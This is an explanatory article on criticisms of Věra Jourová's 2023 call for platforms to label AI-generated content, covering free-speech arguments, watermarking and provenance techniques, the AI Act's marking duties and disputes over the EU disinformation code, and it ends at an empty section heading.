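# Criticisms of Věra Jourová's approach to AI content labelling and disinformation

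## What Jourová asked platforms to do in June 2023

Věra Jourová is a Czech politician who served as the European Commission's Vice-President for Values and Transparency from 2019 to 2024. The Commission is the European Union's executive, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them. Her work there covered disinformation, which is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive or to gain from it, and much of which is legal. On 5 June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, she asked technology companies to detect AI-generated content on their services and label it for users. Some critics of that policy responded to Jourová herself, while others addressed the Commission as a whole or laws that she supported but did not lead.

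Jourová could summon companies to a meeting, tell them in public what the Commission expected, and speak for it to the press, but she could not fine anyone for ignoring the June request. Birchard (2023) reported in *AI content*, for the German broadcaster DW, that firms had no obligation to comply and faced no sanctions if they refused, because she made the request through a voluntary code.

### The rules as they stood

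That code is the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, which dates from 2018 and is a set of voluntary commitments for companies and other organisations. The European Commission's *Find out more about recent measures to strengthen the Code of Practice* describes it as the world's first self-regulatory instrument against disinformation, but also says a 2020 assessment found that it was applied unevenly across platforms and countries. Jourová, the code's main public advocate, and Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, presented guidance for strengthening it in 2021. The European Commission (2022) welcomed the stronger code, which had 34 signatories, on 16 June 2022. A year later it had 44, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, but Twitter had just left.

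The Digital Services Act (DSA), by contrast, is binding law. The EU adopted it in 2022, and its heaviest duties fall on the largest platforms and search engines. They must assess and take steps to reduce "systemic risks", which are broad harms such as those to elections or public debate. Bassini (2025), in *Speech without a Speaker*, points out that these duties cover harmful but legal content, although the law imposes no general obligation to monitor what users post. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Breton and Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the Commission, led work on the law. In June 2023 the largest platforms still had until 25 August to comply.

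The signatories drafted the 2022 code with the aim of turning it into a code of conduct under the DSA, according to the code's Transparency Centre, a public website they run. The code became one in 2025.

The AI Act, which Breton and Vestager also led, was still a draft. According to Gibson Dunn's *European Parliament Adopts Its Negotiating Position on the EU AI Act* (2023), the Commission proposed the law in 2021, the member governments settled their position in December 2022, and the Parliament voted on its own version on 14 June 2023, nine days after Jourová's request. The three institutions then had to agree on a single text. The Commission's proposal contained no specific rules for generative AI, but the Parliament and the member governments were trying to add some. Breton expected the law to take effect in late 2025 "at the earliest", as VOA's *Europe Wants AI Content Clearly ID'd*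 reported. The labelling duties, now in Article 50, were later given a start date of 2 August 2026.

The Commission considered the problem urgent, but a law to address it was years away, so several commissioners proposed stopgaps. Bloomberg's *EU Urges Big Tech to Alert Users About AI's 'Dark Sides'* (2023) lists Vestager's work on an international code of conduct with the G7 countries and Breton's "AI Pact", under which companies would follow the coming rules early. Jourová proposed adding AI to the disinformation code.

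### The request of 5 June

Generative AI was one of several items on the agenda that day, when Jourová and Roberto Viola, who headed the Commission's digital department, met the signatories to review a year's work under the strengthened code. According to Pingen's *Signatories and Commission Assess Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation*, the agenda also covered fact-checking, researchers' access to data, and tools for users. Before the meeting Jourová complained that progress "remains too slow", above all on pro-Kremlin war propaganda, a dispute that predated the worry about AI.

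"The Code today does not cover these sorts of tools," she told the press afterwards, in a remark quoted by The European Conservative (2023), an outlet critical of the policy. She had therefore asked the signatories to create a "dedicated separate track" for them. Her request had two parts:

- Companies that build generative AI into their services should add safeguards so that "malicious actors" cannot use it to generate disinformation. She named Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard.
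- Companies whose services could spread AI-generated disinformation should "put in place technology to recognize such content and clearly label this to users".

She warned that chatbots could produce complex and seemingly well-substantiated text in seconds, that image generators could make authentic-looking pictures of events that never occurred, and that voice software could imitate a person from a sample a few seconds long. ETCentric's *EU Urges Tech Companies to Label All AI-Generated Content* reports that she first called the technology a possible "force for good" that offered new avenues for creative expression, then turned to its "dark side".

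Jourová wanted platforms to label AI-generated content "immediately", although Google's chief executive had told her that his company was still improving its detection technology. According to VOA, she wanted the labels so that "a normal user will clearly see" that no real person had made the text or image, and "that this is the robot speaking".

Jourová's wording left some doubt about what needed a label. Taken literally, "such content" refers to AI-generated disinformation, so a platform would have to decide what is false before it could label anything. But her remark about the normal user covers everything a machine produces, true or false. In a tweet the same day, reproduced in The Decoder's *EU commissioner calls for AI content labeling, but it'll be tough* (2023), the Commission was just as broad, asking signatories to recognise and label "AI content". Bloomberg gave a third reading,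 that companies should label the *services* that could spread AI disinformation. The reading that covers all AI content fits her statements best. It would mean far more labels, but platforms would only have to judge where content came from, not whether it is true.

ETCentric, citing TechCrunch, noted that the DSA already contained provisions on labelling AI-altered audio and imagery on the largest platforms. Jourová's request also covered text, and it came eleven weeks before the DSA deadline. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok included their efforts on generative AI safeguards in the reports they filed under the code that September.

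### Do machines have a right to speak?

PC Gamer's *EU commissioner calls for AI regulations* reports that someone at the press conference asked Jourová whether the new rules could affect freedom of expression. Her answer was the most quoted line of the day: "I don't see any right for the machines to have the freedom of speech" (Chan, 2023, *Is it real or made by AI?*, Associated Press). On Twitter she shortened it to "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not machines."

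This differed from her usual argument. Two months earlier, in Brussels Signal's *Free speech has its limits, says Brussels commissioner* (2023), she had called the Commission a protector of free speech and added that "that freedom has its limits". That claim is about human speech, and anyone who makes it has to weigh the speech against the harm. Her June argument skips this step, because if nobody with a right to free speech is speaking, there is no right to weigh against the harm.

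The reasoning is that freedom of speech belongs to persons and a chatbot is not a person, so a platform that acts on a chatbot's output does not infringe any right of the speaker. A further step, which Jourová left implicit, supports labelling in particular. A label adds a fact about where the content came from without removing the post, so anyone can still read it.

The premise about persons is fairly solid, and the Commission has stood by it. The law firm Taylor Wessing's article *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* quotes a Commission reply stating that "automatically generated and published content does not in itself enjoy any protection". The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds all EU member states, grants freedom of expression to "everyone", and the legal scholar Katja de Vries, whose work Bassini discusses, doubts that this word could include AI systems. However,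 Salib (2024) cites Toni Massaro and Helen Norton for the view that nothing in existing US law "rules out" rights for sufficiently complex AIs. Jourová's slogan also oversimplifies a little, because courts in Europe and the United States already let companies, which are not human, claim free-speech rights.

But the best objection rests on the rights of the people who use AI programs, both to speak and to listen. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson published it in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), two months after Jourová spoke. They concede in their abstract that current AI programs are not people and have no constitutional rights, but argue that the users' rights matter more. If someone has a chatbot turn her notes into an open letter and then posts it, she is the speaker and the chatbot is her tool. Her readers also have an interest in the letter, whoever or whatever composed it. Bassini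 quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski's comparison that, for the reader, a government that censors a political novel written by an algorithm is as much of a problem as one that censors Tolstoy.

Volokh and his co-authors were writing about the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which does not bind the Commission. Bassini makes a European version of their argument. Article 10 of the Convention protects the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it, and the European Court of Human Rights has let recipients sue. In *Cengiz v Turkey* (2015), law professors who used YouTube complained that the Turkish authorities had blocked the whole site to keep people away from ten pages. The court accepted them as victims, even though the order had not targeted them, and found a violation. By that reasoning, a person whom a state cuts off from AI output could complain without first finding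 a human author for it. Bassini deliberately leaves out users as speakers. Aswad's *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (2026) includes them, arguing that international human rights law protects both the person who receives AI output and the person who shares it as part of her own speech. These arguments are about the law in general and do not reply to Jourová, but they apply directly to what she said.

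The half of the objection that concerns listeners is more contestable. Salib himself argues that AI outputs are not protected speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls the appeal to listeners perhaps the most compelling argument for protection, but denies that having an audience is enough to turn output into speech, just as a falling tree does not become a speaker because someone hears it. The same paper accepts that human speech amplified through a language model keeps its protection. The Council of Europe, the intergovernmental body behind the Convention, observes in its *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the Strasbourg court has yet to rule on a generative AI case and that the protection due to AI-assisted expression "is still debated". It proposes considering, among other things, how much control an individual had and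 how far the output reflects what that individual meant. Those criteria would protect the woman with the open letter far more readily than a network of automated accounts, a distinction that "humans, not machines" does not make.

How much this damages Jourová's position depends on what a platform does with the content. The case for labelling is mostly unaffected, because users can still post, readers can still read, and a notice about origin is neutral towards the opinion expressed. That neutrality matters at least in American law, where Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, stresses the difference between restrictions that target a viewpoint and restrictions that do not. Labels do harm when they are wrong, or when they present "the robot" as the speaker although it only tidied the grammar. The Decoder asked at the time whether text would count as AI-generated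 at 100 percent machine content, at 51 percent or at 10 percent. Still, the case for labelling is reasonably good because labels remove nothing, and it would be about as good if machines did have rights.

Demotion, where a platform leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people, differs from labelling because it limits what others receive. DW's *EU asks Facebook, TikTok to identify and label AI deepfakes* (2024) reports that, before the European elections of June 2024, the Commission wanted large platforms to reduce the "virality" of content that threatened the integrity of the vote, as well as to apply labels. That may be defensible, but the justification has to be the danger to the election, as it would be for a post that a person wrote unaided. Removal needs still more justification. Under Article 10, a restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary in a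 democratic society. Removing a defamatory statement can meet that test whoever or whatever composed it. Banning a lawful falsehood is much harder to justify, and the absence of a human author is not enough to justify it.

The safeguards in the first part of Jourová's request prevent a chatbot from producing disinformation, rather than adding information to it as labels do. She confined the request to malicious actors, which narrows it a good deal, but a company has to infer malice from what a user types, and it will sometimes refuse a novelist or a researcher. The Council of Europe's guidance warns that disproportionate filters risk becoming, at worst, censorship. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a free-speech researcher at Vanderbilt University, similarly argued in Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025) that heavy restrictions on chatbots'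 answers harm the diversity of perspectives available to users. The reporters' question about free expression therefore applied more strongly to the safeguards than to the labels, and Jourová's answer did not address that concern about the safeguards.

Some critics of Jourová's agenda object that companies could not deliver the immediate labels she asked for, because nobody can reliably mark or detect AI-generated content. Critics of the disinformation code say either that it was too weak to change how platforms behaved or that it was not really voluntary because the DSA backed it. The broadest criticism, later repeated in a US congressional report, is that EU disinformation policy presses platforms to censor lawful speech.

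## Can AI-generated content be reliably marked and detected?

Andrea Renda, a senior research fellow at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, doubted in June 2023 that companies could do what Jourová was asking. He told Birchard there was no guarantee they could "detect in real time that something is generated by AI". He expected most firms to try, with results "far from 100%". Jourová told reporters that she had asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whether the company had developed such technology fast enough, and that his answer reassured her: "Yes, but we are developing, we are improving the technologies further."

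Both men could have been right, because "detecting AI content" can mean two things. A company can fairly easily recognise content its own systems made if it marked that content beforehand. Recognising content from any system, marked or unmarked, is much harder, but a platform would have to do this to label all the AI-generated content its users post. It is unclear from Jourová's account which of the two Pichai meant.

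### Judging content without a mark

One method is to train a program on many human and AI examples until it picks up statistical differences between them. The program then scores each new post, and the platform labels everything above some threshold as AI-generated. This doesn't require anyone's cooperation, so in principle it can catch content from a generator whose owner wants to hide it. But the differences are a matter of degree, so raising the threshold to mislabel fewer human posts also means missing more AI content.

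When most posts are made by people, even a detector with a low error rate can produce many wrong labels. Suppose users publish a million posts, of which 20,000 (2%) are AI-made, and a detector catches 95% of the AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. It would flag 19,000 AI posts and miss 1,000. It would also flag 9,800 of the 980,000 human posts, so about a third of its 28,800 labels would be wrong. To reduce that share to about 5%, the detector would have to wrongly flag only one human post in a thousand.

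The result depends heavily on the share of posts that are AI-made. If half of the million posts were, only about 1% of the same detector's labels would be wrong. This objection therefore gets weaker as AI content becomes more common, although it still matters to people whose own writing is labelled as AI-made.

### Watermarks

A watermark avoids the guesswork by putting a signal into the content when a machine makes it. In an image, the generator changes the pixels slightly, in a pattern that people cannot see but a matching detector can find. In text, the choice of words has to carry the signal.

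*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) describes a well-known method of marking AI-generated text that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed in 2023. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates according to their probabilities. Before each choice, the software uses the previous token to split the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, in a way that looks random, and slightly raises the odds of the green tokens. A detector that knows the rule can repeat the splits and count the green tokens.

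If half the vocabulary is green each time, a human text of T tokens should contain about T/2 green ones. The detector measures how far the actual count G departs from that:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

With 130 green tokens out of 200, z is about 4.2, and fewer than one in 50,000 human texts would reach that count by chance. A 20-token post with the same proportion has 13 green tokens, which gives a z of only about 1.3, and roughly one human post in eight would score at least as high. The method can therefore have a very low and predictable false alarm rate on long articles, but it is nearly useless on one-line posts, and much of what people share on social media is short.

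Ordinary editing can also damage watermarks. Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) note in *Transparency as Architecture* that compression, resizing and cropping can damage watermarks in images, and that rewriting can do the same in text. Puccetti (2026) explains in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* that making a watermark more durable can make forgery easier. If the mark survives heavy editing, someone can take a harmless marked text, change what it says, and leave the provider's mark on a message that the provider's system never wrote. A mark that breaks at the slightest change is difficult to forge but easy to remove.

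### Provenance metadata

Provenance metadata is attached to the file rather than embedded in the image or text. As Fritz (2026) explains in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, the generator computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and attaches it to a statement such as "generated by AI" with the model's name. The provider then signs the package with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and if someone has altered the image, the hash no longer matches. The leading standard is C2PA, from an industry coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC.

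Such a signature is practically impossible to forge as long as the provider keeps its key secure, but the signature is easily lost. Many image hosts strip metadata from uploads to save space or protect privacy, and C2PA data often exceed 10 kilobytes and are sometimes larger than the image itself. Text copied out of a document loses its metadata too. Fritz adds that C2PA does not require anyone to verify a statement before signing it. The signature shows who signed the information and that it has not changed since, but the information may have been false from the start.

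A valid watermark or metadata label is good evidence that a machine made the content, although marks can be forged. The absence of a mark is hardly evidence that a person made it.

### What the AI Act requires

Jourová had asked platforms to find AI content, but the AI Act, a law she supported but did not lead, gives most of this work to other companies. Article 50(2) obliges the providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in machine-readable form and make it detectable. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of costs and the type of content. The duty does not cover AI that only assists with standard editing. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to tell people when they publish a deepfake. They must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest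 unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

In 2024 the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, published Lisinska and Castro's *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep*. It criticises the Act and Thierry Breton, who had spoken of identifying AI images, videos and texts "by adding digital watermarking", but does not mention Jourová. Lisinska and Castro argue that the required qualities conflict, since a more robust watermark usually changes the content more noticeably. They quote an unnamed Commission official who said lawmakers had expected that "over time the technology will mature", and reply that nobody knows whether it will. Until it does, they want the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, to enforce watermarking only for media where it is "provably secure and robust".

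This is a fair criticism of Breton's sentence, but it is less convincing against the Act, because the recitals also list metadata, cryptographic methods, logging and fingerprinting, and providers only have to do what is feasible. Provable security is also a very high standard. Banknotes don't meet it, but their security marks are still useful. Schmitt and colleagues identify a different weakness in the Act's wording, which leaves unclear who decides what is feasible, by what standard and at what point in a system's life.

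Two Commission-funded studies published in 2026 support much of the technical criticism, though they give only their authors' views. Puccetti compared five families of methods for text and found that they come close to meeting each of the Act's requirements separately, but that no single method meets all of them. None is interoperable unless providers agree to make it so. He suggests a central service where anyone could have a text checked by each participating company's detector. Fritz similarly found several promising techniques for images and video but no complete solution. However, Puccetti is more optimistic than the critics. He considers current text marking effective, robust and reliable overall, with some weaknesses that combining methods would partly fix.

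In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined whether companies use the methods, testing 50 widely used image generators before the duties applied. They asked each generator for a picture of "A PhD student" and a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused to depict Trump, they asked for a deepfake of a flood in Maastricht instead. They then searched the files for metadata and watermarks and read the providers' documentation.

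Only 19 of the 50 systems (38%) used any machine-readable mark, and 12 of those relied on metadata, which is easy to remove. Nine (18%) put a visible label on the deepfake, but five of these let users switch the label off or pay to remove it, leaving four (8%) that always applied one. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models in their own products marked their images, compared with three of the fifteen that offered models under their own brand without saying whose they were. These figures suggest that in 2025 the main obstacle was often companies' lack of effort rather than a lack of techniques. Companies also had a commercial reason to leave marks out, since customers often want pictures without any sign of AI.

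### The code of June 2026

The Commission published a code of practice on 10 June 2026 to show companies how to comply with Article 50. Six independent experts wrote it after consulting more than 180 participants. It is separate from the disinformation code. Companies can choose whether to sign the new code, but Article 50 binds them either way.

The law firm Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that a December 2025 draft of the code already stated that no single marking technique was sufficient. The final version therefore calls for providers to use two layers, which IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, identifies as digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, with fingerprinting or logging as an optional third. The Portuguese law firm PLMJ notes that one mark is enough in some cases, including certain systems inside physical products. Providers who sign also agree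 to offer a detection tool, test their marks before launch and forbid users from deliberately removing them. Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that under the code, deployers should use icons or labels that people will notice under normal conditions, with gentler rules for satire and art.

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, 103 of them as providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, Midjourney and Stability AI had not signed, although the 2025 audit found marks in images from all three.

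Signing the code does not create a presumption of compliance, according to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. In Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026), Paul Friedl had predicted that it would. The European Commission says signatories can still point to the code's measures to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to show national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

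The same regulation gave older systems four extra months to comply with the marking duty. That period has now ended:

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Mark output from systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark output from systems already on the market | Providers | 2 December 2026 |
| Label deepfakes and certain public-interest texts | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |

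Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. According to the law firm COBALT, nobody has to mark content that was circulating before 2 August. Companies had little time to study the official interpretation. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) is dated 20 July, thirteen days before the first duties began, and postponed formal adoption of the guidelines until translations were ready.

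So the legal duty to mark arrived more than three years after Jourová asked for labels "immediately". Some companies moved sooner. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, dates Meta's approach to identifying and labelling AI content to February 2024, eight months after her request. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, reports that Google has since shared its SynthID watermark with OpenAI, NVIDIA, Apple and others. Puccetti considers this kind of agreement between providers necessary, and it gives some support to what Pichai told Jourová about improvement.

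### Privacy and the effect on readers

A mark that works well can reveal too much. Someone who uses an image generator to mock a government may be happy for viewers to know that the picture is artificial, but have good reason to hide who made it and when. Fritz acknowledges a tension between trusted signatures and the creator's privacy. C2PA metadata can record who created a file and how it was edited. When viewers check metadata stored on a company's server, the company can also learn who is looking at which picture.

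This concern grows with the amount of information the mark carries. Souverain distinguishes watermarks that only show whether a text came from the model from "multi-bit" ones that can also encode details such as the provider and the time. Article 50 requires only the first kind. Fritz stresses that it does not require data about the author, and PLMJ reports that the code recommends keeping personal data out of any additional metadata. This answers most of the objection to the marking the law requires, but it does not resolve the objection to logging, where a provider keeps records of its system's output so that it can recognise a text later. Those records could expose a user's private work even if the published text carried no name.

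Massin of Google warns that if overlapping AI labels and legal notices flood online content, people will find it harder to get the context they need. She offers no data, and Google has an interest in lighter rules, but the worry is reasonable. A label about origin does not show whether a claim is true, since an AI-made chart can be accurate and an authentic photograph can have a false caption. Readers who get used to labels may also come to trust whatever lacks one, which would help people who remove marks.

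### Open-weight models and people who ignore the rules

The Commission's answer to the technical critics is that the law does not require perfection. Its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* repeats the qualification "as far as technically feasible" and provides for a review at least every two years. Combining marking methods considerably reduces accidental loss of the marks. If, for example, metadata survive 30% of ordinary reposts, a watermark survives 80%, and the two fail independently, at least one survives 86% of the time.

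Someone who wants to deceive will attack both layers, so their failures are no longer independent and a calculation that assumes independence no longer applies. Puccetti gives an example for text, in which a person strips off the signed metadata and rewrites the passage but keeps the watermark, producing a forgery despite the two layers. Public detection tools also let a deceiver check whether the removal worked. Friedl criticises the code for making public access the default for images, video and audio, where he thinks bad actors have the most to gain. But if access were restricted, the ordinary viewers whom Jourová wanted to inform could no longer check pictures for themselves.

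Marking is harder still with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone can run and modify such a model on their own computer, and can leave out a watermark that separate software adds. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested five of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found no marks from any of them. An open-source licence does not exempt a provider from Article 50, but Rijsbosch and colleagues read the duty as applying to finished systems such as apps and websites, so a developer who publishes only the model may not have to mark anything. Souverain sees promise in building the watermark into the parameters, where it might better withstand later modification, and recommends more research. Model developers can also sign the code voluntarily, as Black Forest Labs, which releases open models, has done.

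This is an especially serious problem for Jourová's purpose, because she wanted labels as a defence against disinformation. The law now reaches companies whose customers share AI pictures without trying to hide anything, and marks should work reasonably well for them. But a propagandist with a modified open model will not add a mark, and fining a law-abiding provider does not change that. Friedl argues on Verfassungsblog that forensic detection, which does not rely on a mark, can be the only remedy for such content. The code leaves this kind of detection optional because it is still unreliable, and a platform that used it on every post would have to accept false alarms.

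## Was the disinformation code too weak, or not really voluntary?

Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought the year before, withdrew from the disinformation code in late May 2023, shortly before Jourová's request. To leave, a signatory only has to notify the task-force, a standing body of signatories and EU bodies that the Commission chairs, according to the text reproduced in the Transparency Centre's *The Code*. Jourová said that Twitter "chose confrontation" and, Birchard reported, promised that officials would scrutinise its compliance with EU law "vigorously and urgently". According to Pingen, Breton posted a reminder that fighting disinformation would be a legal obligation under the DSA from 25 August.

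Neither commissioner could threaten a penalty for leaving the code, so both pointed to the DSA instead. Jourová did so again in September, after a study of more than 6,000 posts in Slovakia, Poland and Spain found that X, formerly Twitter, had the highest ratio of disinformation among six networks. She said Musk was "not off the hook by leaving the code", according to The Next Web's *Twitter/X is biggest source of social media disinformation, EU warns* (2023).

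### How well the signatories complied

The companies that stayed in the code moved slowly on AI content. On 26 September 2023 Jourová commended the large platforms for "starting to put in place safeguards" to tell users when content was synthetic, but urged them to "intensify" their efforts, according to the law firm Akin's *Signatories to the Code of Practice on Disinformation Fight Online Disinformation* (2023). That was sixteen weeks after she asked for labels "immediately". The European Commission's summary of the companies' reports that month gives figures on fact-checking, such as more than 40 million pieces of content labelled on Facebook in half a year, but none on AI labels.

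Independent researchers found that the companies often left out information they had promised to report. Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, examined the first reports under the strengthened code, 859 pages from early 2023. Two coders independently graded the companies' answers on each measure from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). The average was 1.9, and Google scored highest, at 2.1. Twitter scored 1.0, with information missing on every measure, so it had largely stopped taking part months before it left. Even without Twitter, 49% of the measures lacked some of the required description and 58% lacked some of the required data. Asked about tools for media literacy, for example, Instagram described a campaign on privacy settings and screen time.

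The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, assessed what Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok reported for January to June 2024 on eight commitments about users, researchers and fact-checkers (Botan and Meyer, 2025, *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*). Two reviewers per service checked the reports against outside sources. Of the 32 grades, four were "high", sixteen "partial" and twelve "low". Microsoft received "low" on all eight commitments, although Botan and Meyer add that its services have a different risk profile.

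They also surveyed 91 experts about how useful the companies' efforts were, and the answers sometimes differed from the grades. TikTok had no "low" grade, but the experts called its support for fact-checkers "very poor". That judgement rests on little evidence, since Botan (2026) reports in *Accountability in name only* that just four of the fact-checkers surveyed had agreements with TikTok, against eighteen with Facebook. A more general complaint was that fact-checkers rarely learned whether their work had led to a label or reduced a post's reach. Botan concludes that fact-checkers were included by the platforms "without being empowered", and recommends moving from voluntary commitments towards mandatory rules.

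Fact-checkers have a financial interest in the code, because it commits platforms to paying them fairly, but some of their complaints are specific enough to check. *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), from EFCSN, a network of European fact-checking organisations, says that YouTube once listed agreements with "EU-based" fact-checkers that worked in countries such as Myanmar, Brazil and Indonesia. Fact-checkers reviewed 106 pieces of content on LinkedIn in the second half of 2024, down from 252 in LinkedIn's first report, although the platform had 52 million logged-in EU visitors a month. EFCSN considers the code itself "still fit for purpose" and criticises the companies that failed to implement it.

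EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation, puts more of the blame on the EU's governments and the Commission. The governments had approved Council of Europe guidance that recommended independent audits and sanctions for breaking such codes, but they and the Commission ignored it when they negotiated the DSA. As a result, the group argues, a company can join the code, claim to respect it and still do little about disinformation.

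These evaluations mostly measure reporting and the opinions of people who work with the platforms. They do not show how much disinformation the code prevented. But a voluntary code relies on public reporting to hold companies to their commitments, so poor reports are a serious weakness in themselves.

### The commitments that companies dropped in 2025

A signatory can also stay in the code and drop parts of it. It chooses its commitments from a list, and can later remove any that are no longer "relevant, pertinent and practicable" if it explains why. In January 2025, as the code was about to become part of the DSA framework, the companies used this option widely. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) adds up the measures that eleven services of Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok had subscribed to:

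| Area of the code | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for fact-checkers | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Tools for users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Integrity of services | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| All areas, including those not shown | 855 | 586 | −31% |

Some of the decline came from commitments on political advertising, which Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped because, they said, they do not accept such advertising. Democracy Reporting International, a non-governmental organisation that has signed the code, replies that companies should still report how they enforce the ban. Excluding political advertising, the total still fell by 28%.

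The reasons for the other cuts are less convincing. LinkedIn dropped every fact-checking measure as disproportionate to its risk profile, but Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* points out that LinkedIn's own assessment had rated the risk from election misinformation as "high". EFCSN notes that by withdrawing from the fact-checking chapter, YouTube would avoid an audit of those commitments. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" as a reason for leaving other commitments, which makes it more plausible that the coming audits prompted some of the withdrawals.

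Two of Microsoft's cuts affected the AI measures that Jourová had wanted to expand. Bing withdrew from commitments on malicious deepfakes and on manipulation with AI-generated content. LinkedIn withdrew from a commitment on showing users the provenance of digital content. It argued that it would have to develop the technology itself, although the code names the existing C2PA standard as a suitable solution. Microsoft has since signed the separate 2026 code on marking AI content, so these withdrawals do not mean that it rejects marking altogether.

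Meta made smaller cuts, of about 15% for Facebook and Instagram. It kept nearly all its fact-checking measures but warned that it might reconsider. TikTok made its remaining fact-checking commitments conditional on similar services making them too, so one large service's withdrawal could lead to another's.

### Pressure to take part

By contrast, the US House Judiciary Committee's staff report *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) argues that the code was voluntary in name only. It accuses the Commission of a decade of censorship, and much of its evidence concerns Jourová directly.

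The earliest example is from 2016, when Jourová, then the EU's justice commissioner, warned Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Microsoft that they would have to "act quickly" if they wanted to convince her that "the non-legislative approach can work". She was talking about a different code, on illegal hate speech, and politicians often threaten to legislate if an industry does not regulate itself. Still, the warning supports part of the committee's case, because it shows the companies knew they might face a law if they refused a code.

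In April 2021, according to TikTok's notes of a meeting, a member of Jourová's staff called the disinformation code "a bridge to legislation" and added that "content moderation is important". The House report's suggestion that the code circumvented the legislative process is hard to accept, because the Commission had already proposed the DSA in public, and the Parliament and member governments later adopted it. Five weeks after the meeting, the Commission published guidance that openly described turning the code into an instrument under the DSA.

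The strongest evidence that companies felt pressure is a set of internal Google emails from June 2023. Jourová had asked the code's participants whether they wanted to open a subgroup on generative AI, and a Google employee wrote that "we don't really have a choice" about joining. A colleague explained that the groups' agendas were set "under (strong) impetus from the EU Commission", and that the Commission pressed companies that disagreed until there was a "consensus".

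The staff had no obvious reason to exaggerate in private, so the emails are good evidence of how they saw the situation. The timing may help to explain their mood, since Twitter had left the code a few weeks earlier and Jourová had publicly promised to scrutinise the company. But the staff were discussing whether to attend meetings about AI. The emails contain no order to remove a post or change a moderation rule, and they don't show what would have happened if Google had declined. They also come from one company, which had already signed the code, whose task-force the Commission chairs.

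### How the code is tied to the DSA

The companies did have a legal reason to stay on good terms with the Commission. Article 35 of the DSA, which requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, lists taking part in codes of conduct as one possible measure. According to the preamble of the disinformation code, signing up to all the relevant commitments "should be considered as a possible risk mitigation measure".

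On 13 February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed the code as a DSA code of conduct, with effect from 1 July. Since then independent auditors have had to check each year whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they have chosen. If the auditors find problems, the company has a month to address their recommendations and report back to the Commission. The code has become a benchmark for whether platforms are doing enough about disinformation. Companies can decline to sign it, but according to the think tank interface, they must then prove that they meet equivalent standards.

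The DSA was another source of pressure to join. In September 2024, Renate Nikolay, a senior official in the Commission's digital department, told signatories that refusal to join "could be taken into account" when the Commission decided whether a company was complying with the DSA. The House Judiciary Committee saw this as confirmation that the code was effectively mandatory. But Recital 104 of the DSA, as Democracy Reporting International summarises it, already allowed the Commission to count a refusal against a company that gave no valid explanation. A recital guides how officials and courts read a law but does not create a duty of its own. A company with good reasons can therefore refuse, though the Commission both invites it to join and judges its reasons for refusing.

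The European Commission has been inconsistent about whether breaking the code is itself punishable. In a June 2022 tweet quoted by the House Judiciary Committee, it announced that the DSA would back up the code and that companies would therefore be fined if they broke it. Yet while the DSA was still a proposal, the Commission had written that signing up "will remain a voluntary decision of the platform" under the new law too. It still called the code "voluntary" in the title of its announcement *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025).

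The tweet was misleading. DSA fines punish breaches of the law, such as failing to reduce a systemic risk. A broken commitment can be evidence of such a failure, but a company that reduces the risk in another way has complied. The Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for the way X awarded blue checkmarks. X would have had the same legal duties if it had stayed in the code.

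### Why the Commission started with a code

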